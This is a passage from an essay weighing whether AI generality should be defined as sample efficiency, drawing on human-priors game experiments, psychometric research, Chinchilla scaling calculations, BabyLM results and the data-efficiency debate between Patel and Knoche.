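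These results show that generality can be defined and measured without considering learning speed, which is a serious problem for defining generality as sample efficiency. They are much weaker evidence against the prediction, because the tests measured only the skills the agents already had, not how quickly they had acquired them. The more general agents might also have been the faster learners. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues think the measure could also cover learning, using tasks whose difficulty depends on how much training or help the learner gets, but they left that to future research.

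Their "generality" also differs somewhat from Goel's. An assistant that could do every easy task and no hard ones would have perfect generality on their measure, even if it were of little use.

### What people already know about a new game

Learning speed has to be measured from some starting point, and people always start with some prior knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much that knowledge matters. They built a simple video game in which the player has to collect a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players could use the arrow keys but were told nothing about the goal.

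The researchers then changed the game's appearance to remove different kinds of prior knowledge, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. In one version, they changed how the ladders worked instead. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
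| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects are plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge is useless | 20 | 40 |

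In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average time of 20 minutes may well understate how hard most people would find this version, since those who gave up were probably not the quickest.

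To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was too difficult for it. The program did about as well when they hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or the difference between platforms and empty space. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because the program's type of neural network treats similar-looking patches of an image similarly, which would mean that even this supposedly blank learner had a useful prior.

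The small game also allows a rough comparison between people and the program. Forty people needed an average of about 3,000 actions to finish it. Another 40 needed about 6,500 when the researchers replaced the familiar pictures. The program needed about 4 million in both versions, so people were about 1,300 times as efficient in the first and 600 times in the second. The remaining gap might come from a better way of learning, but the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key usually means left, and that games have goals. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the 600-fold gap comes from better learning and how much from this knowledge.

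Chollet would reply that his formula adjusts for priors, so a player who finishes in 1.8 minutes gets less credit for speed if she already knew most of the solution. This is right in principle, but applying it requires measuring what she knew. The exact quantity in his formula is uncomputable, and experiments like this one don't provide an obvious substitute.

Removing several priors together slows people down more than the sum of their separate effects. Hiding the objects among decoys, which also hides their meaning, added 5.9 minutes to the time players took to finish the game. Disguising the empty space and making every platform look different added 5.8. Together, these two changes remove all four kinds of visual knowledge, and their separate effects total 11.7 minutes. Removing all four in the same game added 18.2. People seem to rely on one kind of knowledge when they lose another, so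 the apparent value of each depends on which others they still have.

Chollet recommends comparing systems with similar priors, which avoids the problem when both systems are programs that a researcher can build. Matching the priors of a person and a machine is much more difficult. Dubey and colleagues made an even harder version of their game, with gravity reversed and the keys randomly reassigned, and had great trouble completing it themselves despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Even then, they still had some relevant prior knowledge, since they knew they were playing a game.

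Another objection to equating generality with sample efficiency is that the knowledge that helps people learn quickly can also make them less general. In a separate game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, with extra rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A strong prior speeds up learning in environments it fits but hinders it in others, so the fastest learner in familiar environments may be a poor choice for an unfamiliar one.

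### Whether people have one learning speed

Psychologists have long questioned whether being "a fast learner" is a trait that people carry from one task to the next.

Woodrow argued in "The Ability to Learn" (1946) that the ability to learn is not the same thing as the intelligence that mental tests measure. In an earlier study, *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (1938), he gave people repeated practice at a number of tests and studied which abilities their gains depended on. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind the correlations between many test scores. He asked, among other things, whether practice made performance depend more on speed or on *g*, the general factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

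Equating generality with sample efficiency joins two separate ideas, what somebody can do and how fast they improve. Intelligence tests mostly measure what somebody can do on the day of the test. Gagne (1967), in *Learning and Individual Differences*, complained that only an "arbitrary definition" equates measured intelligence with learning ability, and that the success of intelligence testing had overshadowed the study of how people differ as learners.

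Jensen (1977), a psychologist best known for his work on *g*, illustrated the difference between learning and intelligence with a person who has nobody to compare himself with. This person would notice his skills improving with practice and would probably develop concepts of learning and memory, but Jensen doubted that the idea of intelligence would ever occur to him. Psychologists infer intelligence from differences between people, but they can observe learning in one person over time. A correlation between the two would therefore be an empirical finding, not true by definition.

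More recent evidence is mixed. *Genetic associations with learning over 100 days of practice* used a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic differences associated with how long people stay in education. On a spatial memory task, people with higher polygenic scores started out better but improved less. If the score is a rough sign of general ability, this is the opposite of what one would expect from equating generality with sample efficiency. But the result could arise simply because people who start near the top of a scale have less room to improve. It also comes from only one task. On another task, people with higher polygenic scores tended to perform better both before and after practice.

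*Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, a review of genetic research, supports the idea of a common trait. It reports that many of the genes that influence *g* also influence learning abilities. This overlap is substantial, though somewhat smaller than the overlap between different learning abilities. But "learning abilities" here means how well people do at things like reading and mathematics, not how few lessons they need. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* accepts that people who do well in one mental domain tend to do well in others, but points out that acquiring memories relies on particular brain systems that are at least somewhat independent of other higher abilities.

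A stronger defense of the equation than any of these correlations is that gain scores don't measure sample efficiency. Suppose Ann scores 85% on her first attempt at a task and reaches 90% the next day, while Ben starts at 50% and takes a month to reach 90%. Ben has gained 40 points and Ann only five, but Ann is far more sample-efficient because she needed much less practice to reach 90%. Able people can therefore show small gains and still be fast learners in the sense that matters to an employer.

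That protects the equation from Woodrow's kind of evidence, but Ann is faster mainly because of what she could do before she began, so her advantage may consist largely of priors. If the evaluator subtracts those, as Chollet wants, the comparison is about improvement again, where the evidence for a single trait is weakest.

### Culture as the source of generality

The usual explanation for the range of things people can do is that the brain contains a very general learning algorithm, which people feed whatever data a new problem requires. Yudkowsky's essay "The Power of Intelligence" is a typical statement of this view. The rival explanation is that people have a fairly ordinary learning algorithm but unusually general data, because each generation inherits what earlier ones learned. Its best-known source is Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that people are bad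 at solving problems without the specific knowledge their culture hands down.

People who credit the algorithm think the Moon landing shows that a brain that evolved in Africa can solve problems far outside its original domain. Those who credit culture point out that the United States relied on engineers who had already built rockets for Nazi Germany, and put them in charge. The two sides also explain genius differently. On the algorithm view, Newton and Einstein solved problems in several fields because they had exceptional general intelligence. On the culture view, they were somewhat cleverer than their colleagues, very stubborn, and working at a time when others might soon have found many of the same things.

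If the cultural explanation is right, equating generality with sample efficiency credits the individual learner for what is mostly due to the data. The result would also depend on whether one measures an individual or a whole civilisation. A student can learn calculus in a year, but humanity took thousands of years to invent it, so a civilisation counted as a single learner is extremely general but not at all sample-efficient.

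The obvious reply is that culture depends on fast learners. A child has only a few years to learn a language and the basics of a trade, and if children needed a million times as much speech as they hear, each generation would lose most of what the last one knew. Other animals that live among people absorb very little human culture. So fast learning may have made it possible for culture to accumulate, even if most of what any one person can do comes from culture.

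The video game experiment provides a little evidence against the strongest version of the cultural view, though a two-minute game is a poor test of what people need to build a rocket. Knowing what keys and ladders are for is largely cultural, and players who could not use that knowledge took about two and a half minutes longer. Players lost more time when they could not pick out objects as things worth investigating. Dubey and colleagues cite research that found a basic notion of objects in babies as young as two months, long before most cultural learning.

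The reply about children also depends on a limitation that machines don't share. People have only a childhood in which to learn their culture, but a developer can train a language model on far more text than any child could read, and then copy the trained model. If general data can make an ordinary learner general, people needed to learn fast because of how they pass knowledge on, and an AI agent might not need to. The agent would still need somebody to have produced the data, which becomes a problem when the task is new to everyone.

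### Adaptability without generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, keep fast learning as the goal but reject generality. They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because a list of skills to test would be endless.

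They begin with human limitations. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They argue that Carlsen seems good at chess only because people in general are bad at it. People adapt very well within the range of tasks that mattered for their evolution but cannot see how much lies outside it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain, like a computer, could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no actual brain has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Sample efficiency matters here because the ability to learn anything eventually is of little use to a learner that will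 run out of time or data first.

They also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones. One reason is the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Another is that training a model on one task can make it worse at another. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a success that came from concentrating on one problem, and conclude that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry.

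The theorem supports less than this, because most possible problems have no pattern and nobody has to solve them. The tasks that people pay for have a lot in common, including language, arithmetic and the need to understand what a customer wants. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They also note that some large models send each query to specialised parts of the network, and see this as support for specialisation. But such a model is still one system that can do many things, which is all that Goel's "generality" requires.

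Their own goal is also very broad. A system that could learn to beat people at *any* human task would have more range than most definitions of AGI require, though it would not need all the skills at once. They reject only the word "general" and the requirement to be good at everything simultaneously.

The speed that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure also may not be sample efficiency. They allow for systems that improve through self-play or large-scale simulation, and say that efficiency under realistic resource limits is what counts. If those limits are time and money, a sample-inefficient system could score well wherever it can generate its own practice.

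Their most relevant claim about transformative agents is that AI doesn't need to be general to be useful. Humanity has achieved a great deal without being general in their sense, so AI could too. They don't say the same about fast adaptation, and if they are right that adaptation is what matters, a general agent with a fixed set of trained skills has been built towards the wrong goal. But even if adaptability is the right goal for research, their argument doesn't show that a less adaptable system would fail to change the economy.

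### Why the equation seems true of people

People who know a lot about many subjects are usually quick learners. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that the two are closely correlated in people because people have limited time to learn and limited memory. AI systems have far more of both, so the correlation need not hold for them.

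People have limited time, so the number of professions they master can be evidence of how fast they learn. As a rough estimate, somebody who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours to learn. If an average person needs 10,000 hours to master a profession, eight professions would take an entire career, and anyone who has mastered 12 must have learned faster than average. But if a developer can run the equivalent of ten million hours of practice, a system's mastery of 12 professions, or of 500, is little evidence of how fast it learned. Chollet accepts skill as evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines for the same reason.

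Greenblatt thinks this accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between people and current language models. In his view, the models make up for limited fluid intelligence with very broad knowledge and good rules of thumb, most of which apply only to particular domains. People who judge a model as they would a person therefore tend to overestimate it. If a human lawyer can answer detailed questions about tax, patents and shipping, a client can reasonably expect her to handle an unusual case. The same answers from a model are weaker evidence that it could handle one.

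He also divides fluid intelligence into adaptation within a short task and efficient learning from experience over a longer period. He thinks AI systems are relatively better at short-term adaptation. The distinction is useful because counting samples makes little sense when somebody solves a problem nobody has solved before. It makes more sense to compare how well people and machines use the same feedback during weeks on a job.

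A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that models are good at what they have trained on. Their training has included enormous numbers of short puzzles, questions and programming tasks, but hardly any work that lasts for days and requires learning along the way. If that is the main reason for their weakness on long tasks, more suitable training might fix it without improving their general ability to learn.

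People who find this explanation incomplete point out that humans need very little practice at long tasks. Someone who had only done difficult eight-hour school projects would probably struggle at first with a year-long one, but would learn from working on it and eventually finish. A sceptic who has taught philosophy replies that students who have written only short essays do have trouble with long ones, and that people who do research well have usually completed a few similar projects. The sceptic accepts that a few projects are enough for a person, but attributes this to humans' general efficiency with data rather than a special talent for long tasks.

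Training can also make the two kinds of intelligence hard to tell apart. A model that has had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics may handle a new mathematical problem as flexibly as a person with high fluid intelligence, yet be much less flexible on a subject outside its training. On one account, pretraining gives a model a little flexibility on every subject, and reinforcement learning adds more only on the subjects it covers. Others object that pretraining supplies most of the underlying abilities, and that reinforcement learning teaches the model to combine them and to form habits, such as checking its own work, that could help on many tasks. The difference matters for new jobs, because if the first account is right, an agent that does well in 50 occupations could still be slow to learn a 51st.

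## How much more data machines need than people

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026, Patel estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on close to a million times as much language as a person takes in while growing up. He assumes a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood. (A token is the unit in which language models process text, usually a word or part of one.) That total is about right for someone awake 16 hours a day for 18 years. He puts the models' training data at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

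That holds only near the top of his range:

| Tokens in training | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a LessWrong post from the same month, Samuel Knoche disputes what such ratios mean. He says recent open models are trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million for a person. The figure for a person is also uncertain. Knoche estimates tens of millions of words by age 12, extrapolating from a study of young children, and Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million.

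A more serious problem is that a measure of sample efficiency should compare learners at the same level of skill, and the ratio doesn't. A frontier model has been trained on law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, and Knoche notes that even the language models of 2022 predicted the next word better than people do. Some of the extra data therefore gave the models knowledge that no adult has. But adults can also do things that these models still can't, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

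Comparisons on a single skill avoid some of this. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. Knoche calculates that it then played against itself for another 13,300 years before reaching the game's Grandmaster league. He says a person can become competitive in well under a year. Patel adds that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work.

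Driving is the most common example. Patel estimates that a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its software under supervision. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. Patel argues that the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's total is roughly 3,600 times that, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. The companies may not have trained on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, so these ratios don't measure the difference in training data.

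### Whether the comparison is fair

Knoche argues that most of the gap disappears when the comparisons are examined closely. His first explanation is that they compare a trained person with an untrained network. A teenager learning to drive already understands roads, objects and other people's intentions, while a network that starts from random weights has to learn the equivalent from the same data it uses to learn to drive. People became much slower at Dubey and colleagues' altered video game, where such prior knowledge was useless.

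Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepted in the comments that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. He proposed a fairer test in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

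Knoche replied that the computer in a car is too small. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable weights) if each takes half a byte. He puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so if a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain has over 4,000 times as many. He gave a 60% chance that a much bigger version of an existing program, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. That would be less experience than the teenager's whole life but hundreds of times as much driving practice. His estimate is a guess about a system that nobody has built, and he agrees that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, so Byrnes's point about existing algorithms stands.

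#### Evolution

One can also argue that people arrive pretrained, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the brain. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its roughly 3 billion letters fit into 0.75 gigabytes, since there are only four kinds of letter. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process, including what the brain tries to get better at, and that the equivalent of training happens within each lifetime.

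The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could store, but a short instruction can save a great deal of learning. For example, a drive to investigate anything surprising might take very little space to encode. Knoche describes how Agent57, a game-playing program with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 old Atari titles, including some in which earlier programs had hardly ever found a reward. But Byrnes does not think innate rewards explain much of the human advantage. If evolution did supply the learning process, that would explain why people learn quickly, but it would not make current machines learn any faster.

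#### The senses

Children also see, hear and touch the world. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, the ratio falls to between 100 and 2,000 for models trained on 10 to 200 trillion tokens.

Knoche estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes of information by age 12. The text used to train a large open model contains about 20 terabytes, after adjusting for how predictable language is. The child has therefore received about 15 times more raw information than the model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, however, and Knoche's figure does not fully correct for that.

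Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes thinks, without having checked the figure, that over 99% of sensory data is visual. If losing almost all their sensory data makes so little difference to people's general ability, the quantity of that data can't be what makes them learn quickly. Byrnes also points out that frontier models have trained on images, which a fair count of their training data would have to include. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, adds that deaf and blind people's fluid intelligence is often normal, even though they do much worse on language tasks.

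This is a strong reply to the claim that volume explains the gap, but a weaker one to the idea that people need at least some contact with the physical world. One per cent of Knoche's 300 terabytes would still be 3 terabytes, about a seventh as much information as the text. Touch and movement might also be especially useful for learning what words refer to.

The same essay doubts that the gap can be explained by children choosing what to learn, through exploring and asking questions. In theory, a learner that always picks the most informative example can need few enough examples to account for the whole gap. But the essay notes that the things children choose to look at don't seem very informative.

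### What a larger model would save

Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain may be larger than any current model. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model, a factor of 20. Whether size could explain the data gap depends on how much data a larger model saves, which a standard formula can estimate.

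It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues described a model called Chinchilla. They trained over 400 language models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink.

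Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations. With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the model has to halve the data. The best split is the point where moving a little of the budget either way no longer reduces the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works this out by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, the loss from limited size is β/α times the loss from limited data, so their sum is (1 + β/α) times the loss from limited data.

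Now suppose the developer can make the model infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the developer can cut the data from D to some smaller amount D′ until the data term alone is as large as both terms were before:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging gives the saving in data:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

A, B, E and the size of the budget have all dropped out, so the saving depends only on the exponents.

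In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents were wrong because the original fitting software had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph and refitted the formula to them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) provides a third set of exponents, fitted to results on a different collection of web text with the two exponents assumed equal. The table also gives the data saving from a model 20 times as large, which is Patel's figure for the brain. This saving comes from dividing the size term by 20^α instead of removing it.

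| Exponents from | α | β | Saving, infinite model | Saving, model 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

Patel's own figure of about 10 for an infinite model slightly overstates the saving, but he is right that the exact constants matter little. Moving Besiroglu and colleagues' β up or down by its standard error changes their estimate of the saving from 7.1 to only 6.9 or 7.4. If the formula holds, an infinite model would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 7,000-fold, and a brain-sized model would reduce it to about 12,000-fold.

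The calculation assumes that the developer started from the best ratio of data to model size, which Besiroglu and colleagues put at about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel's frontier model would have that ratio if it trained on 100 trillion tokens. But developers often train a smaller model on much more data because it is cheaper to run afterwards, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. For such a model, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a saving of about 160 times, because the model was too small to make good use of so much data. Knoche's point about car computers is therefore stronger than Patel's factor of 10 suggests.

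It also assumes that the formula works for model sizes and amounts of data far outside the range used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language has one token for every 500,000 synapses. The formula fits badly when there are few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, whose losses were much higher than the formula predicts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to larger training runs.

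Another assumption is that the size and data terms add separately, which means a larger model gets no better at using each additional token. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which the two terms interact. On one large set of results, its error was about a third of the standard formula's when predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half when predicting the effect of more data. For the most distant predictions, which matter most here, the two formulas were nearly equal, with errors of 2.32 and 2.46. Nobody has shown that size could explain a gap of tens of thousands under a different formula, but the limit of 7 or 8.5 describes one way of training networks and may not apply to others.

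Byrnes concedes that the size explanation is coherent but rejects it because brains differ from language models in too many other ways. Brains keep learning throughout life, for example, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like a language model's layers.

### How well machines learn from little data

Internet text has been abundant, so developers have had little reason to use it sparingly. Kim and colleagues expect this to change because the computing power used for pretraining is growing fourfold each year, while the supply of web text is growing by only about 3%. They asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a childhood.

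The usual remedies, repeating the text and using a larger model, soon stopped working because the model memorised the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by keeping a network's weights small. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one very large model.

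Kim and colleagues estimate that, with both methods and unlimited computing, their approach needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one. They extrapolated this from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but predict a similar advantage with more data. When they trained an already pretrained model on mathematical text, their methods did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard procedure did with 73 billion, a saving they put at 17.5 times.

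Knoche describes two other ways to get more from the same data. In one, researchers first trained a network on about 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules, containing no language. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from scratch. In the other, a model learned to write new documents related to those it had already seen. Training on these recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. He expects most further gains to require more computing power for each real example, which fits Kim and colleagues' results.

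#### Language from a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest round with published results. Entrants could train on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest, and could go over them about ten times. The texts included speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

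The contest controls for the amount of language, so its results show how well current methods learn from roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. New network designs and training objectives did best. One winner used a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the best system on language tasks in the 10-million-word contest also learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid during training. Many entrants tried to order the material to help the model learn, as a school would, but this was not among the most effective approaches.

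Two other tracks bear on why people learn faster. In one, a larger model acted as a teacher and could correct the learner's writing, much as a parent might. Its entries generally scored lower than those in the 100-million-word text contest, though some beat the organisers' baseline. In the other, models learned from 2.9 million images as well as text, but Charpentier and colleagues report that such models remain difficult to train. Feedback and vision may still help children, and perhaps nobody has yet found how to make a small model use them well.

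The organisers had hoped to test the models by giving them instructions in a prompt, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. They cite research which found that the internal mechanisms it requires develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for a childhood. A teenager who has encountered 100 million words can learn a card game from a friend's explanation. Models trained on the same amount of language can handle much of grammar, but they generally can't learn new things this way. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a fourth round with a multilingual track.

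#### Games and imagined practice

Programs have come closest to human efficiency in video games. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns a model of how a game responds to its actions, then uses the model to look ahead before each move. It also re-evaluates old experience as the model improves. Its test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games.

Its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, on a scale where the human baseline is 1. Knoche, who reports these results, notes that they were uneven. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It scored 112,000 in Crazy Climber, compared with 36,000 for humans, but only 100 in Private Eye, compared with about 70,000. People did better than every program in the comparison on nine games, mostly those that require long exploration before any reward appears. Knowing what doors and treasure are for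 is especially helpful in those games.

Dreamer 4 (2025) applied a similar idea to Minecraft, a game in which the player explores a large open world and makes tools. It learned to predict the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised in its own simulation of the game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the real game during training. Earlier programs that imitated human players used 100 times as much data and did considerably worse. Dreamer 4 could also learn most of how actions affect the game when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the player's keyboard and mouse input. Even so, 2,500 hours is still over 300 days of play at eight hours a day.

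Knoche thinks this kind of learning is an important part of what language models lack. Byrnes objects to counting only the real experience. Suppose a chess program needed just 100 real games to learn the rules and then played 40 million in simulation. Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a memory is usually not paying attention to anything else, so in people, mental practice replaces new experience instead of adding millions of hours to it.

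The right count depends on the purpose. Byrnes's objection is a good one if the purpose is to understand how brains differ from machines. For a company with plenty of computing power and few real examples, the imagined games cost only money. If sample efficiency means learning from little *experience*, EfficientZero V2 is efficient, because its imagined practice brings in no new information from the world. But it lacks range, since it learns each game separately and does badly at about a third of them.

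### Total and marginal efficiency

The ratio, between 50,000 and a million, measures *total* efficiency, which counts all the experience a model has had since its weights were random. *Marginal* efficiency counts only the further experience a trained model needs to learn one more skill. A model could have very low total efficiency but high marginal efficiency, as Harlow's monkeys did.

Some evidence suggests that language models, once trained, can learn new things from very little data. According to Knoche, a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from a single example. It can also use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow the conventions of a company's code within one session. He sees this as much like a child learning the word "zebra" from one example, which is enough because the child already knows what animals and stripes are.

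Patel disagrees about how much data each additional skill takes, and this is also his best reply to the argument from evolution. Even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for what evolution gave people, he argues, adding skills afterwards should be easy. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking schemes for each new skill. He cites job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files, and compares the training to a student needing decades of courses and millions of exercises to learn the same thing.

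These observations can both be right because the skills differ. A new notation is mostly a rearrangement of things the model already knows, so one example is enough to show it. Professional work depends on many small judgements that nobody has written down, and a company that sells the result needs it to be right nearly every time. Sample efficiency is usually defined relative to a target level of performance, so a model may need one example to do a task passably and 100,000 to do it reliably.

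Patel's evidence also shows what companies spend, which may be far more than their models need. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with mathematical text, the standard procedure used about 17 times more data than necessary. But even the improved procedure used 4 billion tokens, as much language as a person encounters in 20 childhoods, to make an already trained model better at one subject.

The marginal comparison is the relevant one for Goel's definition of intelligence, because by "agent" he means the finished system that people use. Total efficiency matters for judging whether the training method itself is intelligent in Chollet's sense, or for estimating what it would take to train a system from scratch in a field with little data.

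A large gap in total efficiency remains despite attempts to explain it away. Dividing the 50,000-fold figure by the full 8.5 for an infinite model, and then by Kim and colleagues' 5.17, still leaves a gap of over 1,000-fold in language. Using both adjustments is generous, because Kim and colleagues' figure already assumes models of unlimited size. Starting from a million and using the re-fitted exponents leaves a gap of about 27,000-fold. Sensory data could in principle close much of the remaining gap, but the evidence from blind people makes that explanation doubtful. The difference in final skill might also close some of it, but nobody has measured how much.

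There is no comparable figure for marginal efficiency. Current models may learn small tasks that a prompt can fully describe about as fast as people do, but they seem to need far more practice for skills that take people months to learn. Neither Knoche's examples nor Patel's job listings show how much of a supposedly new skill was already in the model's training data. A fair measurement would need tasks that are new to both the person and the model.

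## Tests of learning new tasks

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is the best-known attempt to test people and machines on tasks that are new to both. He introduced it alongside his 2019 paper. Nobody can compute the formula in that paper, so ARC instead tries to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle requires only a little basic knowledge, comes with a few examples, and follows its own rule. If all test-takers start with the same priors and experience, differences in their scores reflect differences in learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two more versions under the name ARC-AGI.

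### Puzzles with a new rule each time

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, each grid no larger than 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) mentions reflection, symmetry and gravity as ideas behind some of the rules.

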